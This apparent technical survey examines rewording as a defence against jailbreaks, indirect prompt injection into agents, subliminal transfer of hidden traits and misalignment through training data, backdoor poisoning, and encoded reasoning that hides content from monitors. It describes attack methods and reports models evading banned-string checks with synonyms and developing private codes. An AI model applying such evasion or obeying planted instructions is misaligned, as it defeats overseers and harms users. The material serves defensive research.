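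A fluent jailbreak works through its meaning, which a faithful paraphrase keeps. For example, it might describe a fictional world in which a crime is legal and ask a character to explain how to commit it. In the same tests, one paraphrase cut the success rate of optimised strings from 53% to 7%, but it cut the success rate of fluent jailbreaks only from 76% to 43%.

Optimised strings can carry some meaning, however. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna, a small open model, paraphrase 100 prompts containing such strings, it turned the string into a readable instruction in 83 of them, such as to finish in a cheerful tone or answer in Korean, and dropped it from the other 17. The researchers then showed people an answer that one of two strings had produced, along with paraphrases of both prompts. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing,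 so the model had apparently responded to some of the meaning that the paraphrases captured. But the jailbreak rarely still worked after paraphrasing, even when that meaning was kept.

An overseer should check prompts for gibberish before paraphrasing them, because paraphrasing makes gibberish read more like ordinary text. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is, averaged 8.3 for the prompts with optimised strings and 3.4 after paraphrasing, close to the 2.9 average for harmful requests with no string. A perplexity filter placed after the paraphraser would therefore have little to detect.

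### Testing the defence

To find out whether rewording protects a particular model, an overseer can run a five-step test.

1. Send the model harmful requests with no jailbreak and count how many it answers.
2. Add jailbreaks of both kinds, optimised and fluent, and count again.
3. Reword those prompts, send the new versions and check the answers. A reworded prompt may look harmless and still get a harmful answer.
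4. Reword a set of ordinary requests and judge the answers against the original requests. An answer to a distorted request can look perfectly good to a judge who sees only the distorted version.
5. Repeat the second and third steps with testers who know about the paraphraser and can keep trying.

The count in the first step sets a realistic target, because rewording can remove a jailbreak but can't make a model refuse a request it would have answered without one.

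### The baseline defences of 2023

The first widely used results come from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), which tested simple protections against optimised strings. Research on fooling image classifiers had usually adopted a threat model (a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do) that allowed only tiny changes, so that a picture still looked normal to people. Jain and colleagues saw little point in this rule for chatbots, because nobody inspects the prompts. They instead limited the attacker's computing budget to 513,000 model runs, the number used by an earlier attack.

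They also distinguished white-box attackers, who know everything about the defence, from gray-box attackers, who can't see key parts of it. They treated protection against white-box attackers as an aspiration, because someone with full access to a model could retrain it to remove its safeguards and wouldn't need a jailbreak.

GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the prompts, and three small open models answered them. The table shows how often each model complied with a harmful request.

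| Model | Request alone | With optimised string | With string, then reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Rewording removed almost the whole effect of the string on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complied with nearly everything even without the string, so the string had added almost nothing. Alpaca's compliance rate fell a little because the paraphraser sometimes returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase when given a harmful prompt. An attacker therefore has to get past the safeguards of two models. On Vicuna, paraphrasing never turned a failed attack into a successful one, though it could in principle do so by cleaning up a garbled attack.

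Paraphrasing prompts lowered the quality of Vicuna's and Alpaca's answers to ordinary requests by about 10%, and of Guanaco's by 15%. Occasionally the paraphraser answered a request instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The researchers also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which must have hurt long requests.

The researchers compared paraphrasing with two alternatives. One was a perplexity filter, which rejects unpredictable prompts. It caught nearly every optimised string, and when the researchers tried to make the strings more predictable, they became much less effective. But the filter also rejected 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts, depending on the version. It can't catch fluent jailbreaks, because the researchers set its threshold to let through every harmful request written in normal English.

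The other alternative, retokenisation, keeps the text unchanged but splits it into smaller tokens, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying". It reduced the strings' success rate only to 52% for both Vicuna and Guanaco. It also made Vicuna comply with more harmful requests that didn't contain a string, 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse only normally tokenised requests.

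Jain and colleagues thought the most realistic use of a paraphraser was to reword only prompts that a filter had flagged. An honest user whose prompt triggered the filter would still get an answer. If the filter flags 9% of ordinary prompts and rewording makes answers 10% worse, the average loss is about 0.9%. The true loss may be larger, because the prompts a filter flags, such as those full of code, are probably harder to reword than most. Fluent jailbreaks would pass the filter and so would not be reworded.

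The researchers were careful not to call these defences secure. With full access to another paraphraser, they found an input that made it reproduce exactly a string the attacker had chosen. They expected this to be much harder without that access. They also suspected that the defences did well partly because the programs that search for attack strings were still weak, and warned that this might change quickly.

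### Voting over several rewrites

A single paraphrase may happen to preserve an attack, so Ji and colleagues' defence, SemanticSmooth, makes ten copies of a prompt and rewrites each one. The model answers all ten, and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The user then receives a random answer from the larger group. For each prompt, a small trained network chooses from seven kinds of rewriting, including paraphrasing, summarising, translating and correcting spelling.

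To see what a vote can achieve, suppose there are five independent rewrites and the attack survives each one with probability p. The attack wins the vote if it survives at least three, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If an attack has a 0.3 probability of surviving a single rewrite, it succeeds against the vote with probability 0.16, so voting roughly halves the risk. If the probability of surviving one rewrite is 0.7, the attack succeeds against the vote with probability 0.84, and a single rewrite would be safer. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps when an attack depends on its wording and hurts when most rewrites keep the harmful effect.

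Real rewrites aren't independent, because they all start from the same prompt and keep the same meaning, and usually the same paraphraser writes them and the same model answers them. If, for example, 30% of attacks survive every rewrite and the other 70% survive none, a single rewrite fails to stop 30% of attacks, and so does a vote over five or 500 rewrites.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo look similar. A single paraphrase failed to stop 6.7% of optimised strings. If ten paraphrases had each failed independently at that rate, the attack would have won or tied the vote on about one prompt in 4,000, but a vote over ten paraphrases failed on 7.7%. The comparison is rough because the two defences gave the paraphraser different instructions, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. The attack must have kept working on the same few prompts across many paraphrases.

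The next table shows how often attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded. In the column for repeated attempts, the attacking program could test fluent jailbreaks on the defended model and revise them. In the other two attack columns, the jailbreaks came from attacks on the undefended model. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over an older model's.

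| Defence | Optimised strings | Fluent jailbreaks | Fluent, repeated attempts | Ordinary answers preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 76% | 57% | 95% |
| One paraphrase | 7% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Ten paraphrases | 8% | 39% | 41% | 82% |
| Ten summaries | 4% | 9% | 28% | 77% |
| Ten rewrites chosen by the network | 4% | 7% | 22% | 87% |

Using ten paraphrases hardly helped, but changing the kind of rewriting helped a great deal. Summaries did well against fluent jailbreaks because they are less faithful than paraphrases. A summary can leave out a jailbreak's fictional setting and keep only the request, which the model then refuses. It can also leave out details that honest users need, which is probably why summaries scored lowest on ordinary requests.

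The network did best because it could choose heavier rewriting for suspicious prompts and lighter rewriting for the rest. It was trained on jailbreaks from the same two programs that supplied the first two columns, though not on the same prompts, so those figures may overstate its performance. However, it also cut the success rate of a third automated attack, which it wasn't trained on, from 85% to 5%.

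The column for repeated attempts is a better guide to real use, because attackers can usually try again. In that column, the success rate against the full defence was 22%, three times the rate for jailbreaks prepared in advance. The researchers couldn't run this test with optimised strings, because the search for those strings relies on calculations that can't be done through the defence. Their results therefore don't show how well SemanticSmooth would resist strings optimised against it.

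SemanticSmooth is also slow. With Vicuna on a single GPU, the average response took 0.7 seconds without a defence, 1.7 seconds with one paraphrase and 51 seconds with the full system. Running the full system on four GPUs in parallel cut its time to 3.4 seconds. An overseer might accept that delay for the chosen mix of rewrites, but ten plain paraphrases wouldn't justify it.

None of these defences is guaranteed to work. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* points out that provable defences exist, but each proof covers only a specified set of changes to a prompt. An attacker who can write an entirely new request isn't limited to that set.

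### When the paraphraser is the target

A paraphraser receives the attacker's text before any other model, and it may follow instructions in that text instead of rewording them. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) shows how much this matters. The study used a rule that nobody could dispute, which was that a model must never write the word "purple". Three small models trained to follow the rule did so every time on ordinary questions. Optimised strings nearly always made them break it, but adding ChatGPT as a paraphraser stopped almost all of those attacks.

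The researchers then designed attacks for the case where the attacker knows about the paraphraser, and the defence stopped only 10% to 38% of them, depending on the model. The attacks did not require access to ChatGPT's internals, so keeping a paraphraser's internals secret gave little of the protection that Jain and colleagues had hoped for in this case.

A broken paraphraser can also look like a good defense. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to paraphrase hostile inputs, but it kept returning the same sentence about its training cutoff date until they changed its instructions. An overseer who counted only successful attacks might have rated the broken version highly, because the model behind it never received an attack.

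It therefore makes sense to give the paraphraser no tools and no access to private data, so that an attacker who takes control of it can do little more than choose its output. The overseer should also check that the output is a paraphrase of the input. Looking for long passages copied word for word would catch some attacks on the paraphraser, but harmless prompts often contain passages that the paraphraser has to copy.

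Heavy rewording damages code, quotations and figures in prompts, just as it did in the loan summaries. Some requests are also about the wording itself. If a user asks a model to correct "Their going home tomorrow" and the paraphraser changes this to "They are going home tomorrow", the model has no error left to correct. Ji and colleagues measured how often GPT-3.5 Turbo met explicit requirements, such as writing an answer entirely in lower case. It met them 64% of the time with the original requests, 53% after one paraphrase and 59% with the network's choice of rewrites.

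An overseer can tell the paraphraser to leave code and quotations alone, but then anything an attacker puts in them gets through unchanged.

### Instructions planted in documents

An AI agent, a model that can use tools and take actions, often reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers. An attacker can plant an instruction in one of these, such as an instruction to send a private key to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The overseer can reword each document before the agent reads it, but a planted instruction usually relies on its meaning, which rewording is meant to preserve, and the paraphraser can't easily tell it from instructions that belong there.

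Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *INFUSE*, a set of computing tasks for agents that work by typing commands. They compared defences on five models and 20 planted instructions, using up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The paraphraser was the same model as the agent. It had to rewrite each text as neutral, factual information, removing any commands but keeping code, file paths and numbers.

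| Defence | Runs in which the attack influenced the agent |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58% |
| Separate safety classifier | 44% |
| Rewording what the agent reads | 42% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 26% |
| Telling the agent to follow only the user's instructions | 14% |

Repeating plain instructions to the agent after every text it read worked far better than rewording and left the documents intact. But it also changed the share of tasks completed, which rose by 42 percentage points for one model and fell by 17 for another.

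With two of the five models, attacks succeeded slightly more often after rewording, by 2.5 and 4.9 points. The researchers tested rewording on only seven of the ten tasks for those models, so the increases may come from the choice of tasks. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had followed the planted instruction.

Still, neutral rewording could plausibly backfire. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes three tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked from a web page with a false security alert. The agent flagged the alert as suspicious and refused when it was told to change a record, but when the alert stated a false finding as fact, the agent accepted the finding and repeated it in a report to a senior manager. A paraphraser that turns commands into neutral statements might therefore remove the cue that would have led the agent to refuse. Three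 cases are very few, and neither study tested this explanation directly.

The paraphraser was told to preserve code, which may be another reason for the weak result in *INFUSE*, because an instruction planted for this kind of agent can consist largely of code. Letting the paraphraser change code would break legitimate tasks. The same conflict arises with ordinary language. *PARSE* notes that paraphrasing performs well in artificial tests where planted instructions have distinctive phrasing, but that it also rewrites legitimate statements of authority. If a maintenance guide said "Do not restart the server before noon" and a paraphraser removed this as a command, the agent would miss a warning it needed.

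The attackers in *INFUSE* hadn't designed their instructions to get past a paraphraser. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave attackers full knowledge of the defence, and more than half of the attacks succeeded against each of eight defences, including paraphrasing. This was a harsh test, and it covered only two small models and one defence at a time, but it suggests that none of the eight should be an agent's only protection.

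Rewording the user's question instead of the document doesn't help much either. Many systems search a collection of documents for text relevant to a question, and an attacker can write a document to appear in the results. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), rewording the questions before the search typically reduced such documents' chance of appearing by less than 10%. Attackers who prepared for several wordings of each question recovered the loss on all 11 datasets.

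### Checking the answer instead of the prompt

Kim and colleagues concluded that overseers should pay more attention to a model's outputs than to its inputs. They divide a defence into a definition of what is unsafe and a way of enforcing it. A defence that works on the prompt has to predict whether the answer will be unsafe, and an attacker can exploit every wrong prediction. A check on the answer can apply the definition directly. For example, if an answer is defined as unsafe when it contains the word "purple", a program that searches each answer for that word enforces the definition perfectly, whatever the prompt was.

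Real definitions of harm are much less precise. The researchers took a benchmark on which five models gave toxic answers 32% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, and blocked every answer that an automatic scorer called toxic. The rate fell to zero for all five, with no loss of accuracy on a set of reading questions. But it had to fall to zero, because the benchmark used the same scorer to define toxicity. The researchers present this as a criticism of the benchmark. When they instead blocked answers with a classifier built to recognise harmful answers to jailbreaks, it rejected 64% of one model's answers to the harmless reading questions, and the model's score fell from 52% to 17%.

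Their argument is therefore sound for enforcement. Checking the answer doesn't require predicting what the model will write, and it leaves honest users' prompts intact. However, the check is only as good as its definition of harm, and an attacker can try to get a harmful answer in a form that the classifier doesn't recognise. Checking also takes time, and if the system has to check the whole answer first, users can't watch it appear word by word.

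With agents, the overseer has to check each action before it happens, and an action is often hard to judge in isolation. Copying a file, for example, may be part of the user's task or part of a theft. Nguyen and colleagues tested two programs that compared each command with rules based on the user's original request. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and with one model, attacks succeeded more often. One of the programs also cut the share of tasks completed by between 64% and 75% on three of the four models for which they measured it. They had adapted both programs from systems designed for other kinds of agent, so the originals may do better. Even so, checking the output instead of the input doesn't guarantee an improvement.

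Retraining the agent's model to ignore planted instructions worked better, cutting the rate of successful attacks by 55% for a smaller model and 74% for a larger one.

An overseer can also make rewording less useful to attackers by running several checks in a row. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that compares each prompt with known jailbreaks and then has a second component examine it. The researchers reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to make them look less like the known ones. Of these, 232 passed the comparison, 48 also passed the second check, and 20 got a harmful answer, a success rate of 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for the original jailbreaks. The rewording had apparently removed some of what made them work. But the researchers tested only one small model and reworded the prompts only to beat the comparison. An attacker who kept the versions that produced harmful answers would probably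 do better.

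## Rewording training data to remove hidden traits

A flaw in the training data can affect everything a model does afterwards, while a jailbreak usually affects one conversation. Developers who train on another model's text try to filter out examples that mention anything unwanted. These filters miss subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from text that never mentions it. Rewording the text can weaken the hidden signal, but the paraphraser can also pass on traits of its own, so developers need to test whether it worked.

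### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment with the owl-loving teacher in *Subliminal Learning*. The teacher and the student were copies of the same base model. The teacher continued short lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They fine-tuned the student on the rest, then asked it in many different ways what its favourite animal was. They compared its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no favourite.

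The students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the version published in *Nature*. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a larger effect with a seven-billion-parameter model and a teacher with a preference for cats. The model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before fine-tuning, 2.9% after training on a neutral teacher's numbers and 91.1% after training on numbers from the teacher that preferred cats. Fine-tuning on numbers alone therefore didn't create the preference.

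Cloud and colleagues looked for signs of the traits in the data by reading many examples and asking language models to classify them, but neither method worked reliably. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning for maths problems.

A misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, can also pass on its misalignment. The researchers took a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, had it reason through maths problems, and kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of other teachers didn't. Number sequences also transmitted misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. This is more worrying than passing on a preference for owls, because a careful developer would also keep only correct, harmless-looking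 answers.

### Why imitation can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the student takes a small enough training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, its weights move towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

A made-up model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its liking for owls is a, its tendency to write the number 7 is a + b, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls changes its weights to a = 1 and b = 0, so it also writes more sevens. A student is then trained to write as many sevens as the teacher. Both weights have the same effect on sevens, so they change equally and end at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The student now likes owls half as much as the teacher, although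 it has only trained on numbers.

In a different base model, the tendency to write sevens might be b − a. The same training would then give a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, which would lower the student's preference for owls.

A simplified version of the general argument uses a matrix J for how a model's outputs change when its weights change slightly. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and

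Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's. But the theorem covers only one small step, so experiments are needed to show how far the student will move and whether its behaviour will change noticeably.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift from the teacher's numbers. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The shift makes a model talk about cats, which a filter can catch, but it also changes which numbers that particular model tends to write. Another model represents cats differently, so training it on the same numbers doesn't shift it towards cats.

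This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that passed to students tended to be those the researchers could produce by adding the shift directly. Preferences for four of the animals, including rabbits and frogs, neither passed to students nor appeared when the researchers added the shift.

### Rewording the requests

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of tokens carries the hidden trait. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would continue a list of numbers in almost the same way, but occasionally they would choose different next tokens. The researchers call these divergence tokens, and they made up about 5% to 18% of the data. Students trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the trait, while students trained on all the other tokens acquired little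 or none of it.

The researchers also found that simple paraphrasing mostly suppressed the effect. They reworded the requests to continue a list, but not the numbers the student was learning to write, so the student trained on requests worded differently from those the teacher had answered. Paraphrasing worked even when the biased teacher did the rewording. Mixing data from two teachers with the same preference, one based on Qwen and the other on Gemma, usually suppressed the effect too.

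Other evidence confirms that the surrounding text matters a great deal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a student model learned from numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. During training, a standard opening instruction identified the student as Qwen. With the same instruction, the trained student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers about favourite animals. Without it, the figure was only 13%, not far above the 9% before training.

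Rewording requests is a sensible precaution because it takes little effort and leaves the answers unchanged. But the evidence for it comes from simple preferences and lists of numbers, and that evidence doesn't show that rewording the answers would remove a trait.

### When the paraphraser has the trait

In an experiment by Gisler and colleagues, a model biased toward dolphins did the paraphrasing itself. Its rewordings of unrelated sentences raised the student model's preference for dolphins by about 19 percentage points. When the paraphraser was biased toward eagles instead, the effect was 11.1 points.

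The researchers then had the dolphin-loving paraphraser reword sentences attacking dolphins, one of which called them "vicious bullies". Students trained on these rewordings still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than students trained on a neutral paraphraser's rewordings. For eagles, sentences that contradicted the preference had an effect of 12.8 points, slightly larger than that of unrelated sentences. Frequent mentions of the animals don't explain these effects, because the neutral paraphraser's versions of the same sentences didn't significantly change either preference.

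Unfaithful paraphrasing doesn't seem to explain it either. A model judge rejected any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for fidelity, and a second judge disagreed with only about 2% of those the first accepted. The dolphin-lover did sometimes change the meaning, for example by turning a call to move money away from dolphins into a call to give them more. But the researchers found softened or reversed meanings in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin sentences they checked. No one checked the whole set by hand, so subtler differences in meaning might still have contributed.

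This is compatible with Schrodi and colleagues' result, because the two teams reworded different things. Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a student to reproduce the answers, so the student learns the word choices of whichever model wrote them. Rewording a request changes the context in which the student learns those choices, while rewording an answer replaces them with the paraphrasing model's own. This is also why detectors can often recognise a paraphraser's style. If the paraphrasing model has a hidden trait, the student may acquire that trait instead.

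Neither team tested the case that matters most to a developer, in which a trustworthy model rewords a biased teacher's answers. Lists of numbers can't be used for this test, because numbers have no synonyms. The closest evidence, from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), is discouraging. A different model reworded every answer in data carrying a planted preference, but the rate at which students named the planted favourite fell only from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for its smaller version, averaged over four favourites.

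One likely reason is that some of the signal was in the text's meaning, which a faithful paraphraser would keep. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in this kind of data, and that people and model judges could often identify them.

### How much protection a different base model gives

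The early experiments suggested choosing a paraphraser with a different base model from the student's. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. Models with different names can therefore share an origin, and a developer may not be able to find out whether they do.

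Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the rule more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used families of small open models whose history is public, including the 160-million-parameter Pythia models. As in the owl experiment, the teachers preferred a particular animal and wrote numbers. The researchers counted the runs in which the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

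| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) | Largest gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same random starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
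| Different size | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The starting weights in this table are the random weights a model has before any training. The theorem requires the teacher and student to be the same trained model when fine-tuning begins, so only the first row meets its condition. Transfer was much weaker in the other rows but still occurred. Between different architectures, 774 runs beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 229.

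The median gains leave out the unsuccessful runs, so they overstate what a typical run produced. The largest gains come from hundreds or thousands of runs with varied training settings, and a developer would be unlikely to see one. Even so, an unrelated paraphraser reduces the risk without eliminating it. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than in the other, so a test with model A as the teacher and model B as the student doesn't show how much would transfer if they swapped roles.

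In the same experiments, the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the overall frequency of each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. A faithful paraphraser has to copy figures exactly, so it would also preserve their frequencies and could leave some of the effect in place.

An unmodified copy of the student's starting model may also be a reasonable paraphraser. Although it shares the student's base, it has no trait that the student lacks, so by the logic of the theorem it has nothing new to pass on. The danger comes from a related model that someone has fine-tuned or given instructions containing opinions. However, the unmodified copy may be too weak to reword difficult material without errors.

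### Testing whether the rewording worked

A developer can combine these findings into a procedure.

1. Choose a paraphraser from a different base model, with a known history if possible. Test it for unwanted traits and run it without any instruction that gives it preferences.
2. Reword the answers in a large sample of the data and check that the facts survived. Keep the unreworded originals as a control.
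3. Prepare a neutral control as well, such as answers to the same requests from a model known not to have the trait, reworded by the same paraphraser.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each of the three versions.
5. Test all three students for the trait, with direct questions and with ordinary tasks.

Suppose the trait appears in 40% of the answers from the student trained on the originals, 12% from the student trained on reworded data and 5% from the neutral one. The original data added 35 percentage points and the reworded data added 7, so rewording removed 80% of the effect. If only the student trained on reworded data had shown the trait, the paraphraser would be the most likely source.

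A test in which no student shows the trait is much harder to interpret, because the test may be too weak to detect it. Running the test on a planted preference, such as a love of owls, would show whether it can detect anything.

The test students should have few trainable weights but the same base model as the final student, because an unrelated small model might not acquire a trait that the final student would. The usual solution is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent changes it can make.

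Small adapters are very sensitive to hidden traits. Feng and colleagues trained student models on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all of its weights fine-tuned, even though the adapter has less room to change. The researchers suggest that a simple preference may be an easy way for a restricted model to fit the data, whereas a less restricted model can memorise individual examples. If so, more complicated traits might need larger adapters.

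The amount of data matters too. With 500,000 different sequences, a student acquired the preference strongly even when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights. Repeating a set of 10,000 sequences up to 40 times didn't make up for the lack of new ones. A developer who fine-tunes all the weights on a small sample could therefore miss a trait that the final model would acquire from the full data.

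Training settings have already misled researchers. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate rank and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, so they called it an artifact of LoRA. But they had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every adapter, and Feng and colleagues traced the weak results at low ranks to that choice. With a suitable rate for each adapter, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. A developer should try several rates and discard students that no longer write coherently.

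A test can also miss a trait because of the questions it uses. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but when answering everyday questions they mentioned the animal they had learned to prefer. The wolf result is a reason to test each student first with the opening instruction it had in training, and then with the one it will have in use. Nief and colleagues also found that results varied more with the random choices made while generating the data than with those made in training, so training on several independently generated samples is more informative than training repeatedly on one.

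### Finding a trait nobody has thought of

All this assumes the developer knows which trait to test for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for an unknown one. The researchers use the same teacher to produce several quite different datasets, train a separate copy of the base model on each, and compare how the copies' weights changed. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills the copies learn should vary with the task.

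Suppose four datasets push the weights in one direction by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and in another by 5, 1, 9 and 1. The second direction has the larger average, 4 instead of 1, but it varies far more. Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the first direction and about 0.4 for the second, so the first is the better candidate for a hidden trait. With Δ̄ for the average change in the weights and S for the matrix of variances and covariances, the method calculates

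û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

The developer then amplifies the change along direction û and reads what the model writes. In tests with animal preferences, the model began to mention the preferred animal in answers about unrelated subjects. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance.

The method always returns some direction, even when there is no harmful trait, so someone has to interpret it. A teacher's ordinary style, such as short sentences, might be just as consistent across datasets as a hidden preference. The developer could check a paraphraser by treating it as the teacher and having it reword several unrelated datasets, although Egan and colleagues didn't test this.

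### Rewording against planted triggers

In data poisoning, an attacker adds bad examples to a model's training data. Some attacks plant a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in a prompt. Others have no trigger and weaken the model's safeguards in general.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, reworded poisoned data before training four open models with one to eight billion parameters on it. They tested five backdoor attacks and one attack without a trigger. The table shows averages over the four models.

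| Training data | Backdoor attacks that succeeded | Harmful requests answered after poisoning without a trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not reworded | 75% | 69% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41% | 62% |
| Rewritten with a safety instruction | 40% | 60% |
| Rewritten with the instruction and harmless examples | 31% | 31% |

Plain paraphrasing nearly halved the success of the backdoors, presumably because it often changed the trigger or separated it from the behaviour the attacker wanted. It did much less against poison without a trigger, and for two of the four models it didn't help at all. This is expected, since a faithful paraphrase of a harmful answer is still harmful.

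The most successful version looked up harmless examples similar to each piece of training data and showed them to the rewriter. Most of the improvement came from these examples, since the safety instruction alone did hardly better than a plain paraphrase. Even so, the models answered 31% of harmful requests after the trigger-free attack, compared with 13% before any poisoning. The attacks came from earlier research and hadn't been adapted to rewriting.

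Rewriting the data added a modest amount of time. In one comparison, rewriting, training and testing took 6.5 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes without rewriting. Halloran and Bhatt also point out that backdoors can survive later safety training, which is a good reason to clean the data before training a model on it.

Rewriting with harmless examples works against trigger-free poison because it changes what the text says, so it isn't faithful paraphrasing. When the researchers rewrote a harmless training set this way, the four models' average scores on seven general tests stayed the same or rose by up to 2.4 points. Those tests don't measure whether particular facts in the training data survived, so a developer working with medical or security text would have to check that the rewriter hadn't removed the dose that makes a drug dangerous or the description of a flaw that a programmer needs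 to fix.

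## Testing a model's reasoning for hidden content by rewording it

Comparing a copy of a model trained on original text with one trained on reworded text can reveal hidden reasoning as well as hidden traits. Researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two of the company's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, and rewording the maths traces made almost no difference for either model. This is good evidence against a hidden code that the paraphraser would have erased, but much weaker evidence against a code in the meaning of the traces or one that a model uses only for other tasks.

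### What encoded reasoning would be

As an example of encoded reasoning, suppose a model has to track a coin through a long series of flips. It could write "heads" or "tails" after each flip, which anybody can follow. Or it could use a numbered list whenever the coin shows heads and a bulleted list whenever it shows tails, then look back at the list style to recall the result. A monitor would see ordinary working and not notice that the lists record the coin's state.

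A model can develop a code in its reasoning without anyone teaching it one. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat what it wrote on successful attempts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a reasoning trace that nobody can follow gets the same reward as a clear one. Any habit of wording that helps the model reach right answers will therefore grow stronger. A penalty for long traces further favors a code, because a code can be more compact than English. Roger considers large training runs on maths and programming among the most likely places for a code to appear, because companies do so much of this training.

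Penalising what a model writes can also change its wording. Anwar and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Skaf and colleagues trained a small model to solve reasoning problems while a simple program checked its traces for banned strings. The model learned to use look-alike characters and synonyms instead, which a person could still read. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded a model for correct loan decisions that depended on an applicant's nationality. The model first conveyed the nationality through the tone of its summaries, which any reader could pick up. After much more training, it switched to a private code that helped it more than it helped the untrained version of the same model.

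Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to find hidden codes in it. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether they served a purpose or were a harmless by-product of training. A well-made code would look like normal text. Researchers therefore measure how a model's performance changes when they reword its reasoning.

### The paraphrase-and-distill test

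Overseers can reword a model's reasoning while it works and see whether its answers get worse, but they may get worse just because the text looks unfamiliar. When Roger asked Claude to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without rewording anything, its accuracy on maths problems fell by 7%. The paraphrase-and-distill test avoids this problem by training fresh copies of the model to reason in the reworded style.

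1. Collect traces that led to correct answers from the model after reinforcement learning.
2. Have another model reword each trace, keeping the steps and the final answer.
3. Take the base model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Fine-tune one copy on the original traces, a second on the reworded traces and a third on the same problems with empty traces.
4. Give all three copies new problems and compare their scores.

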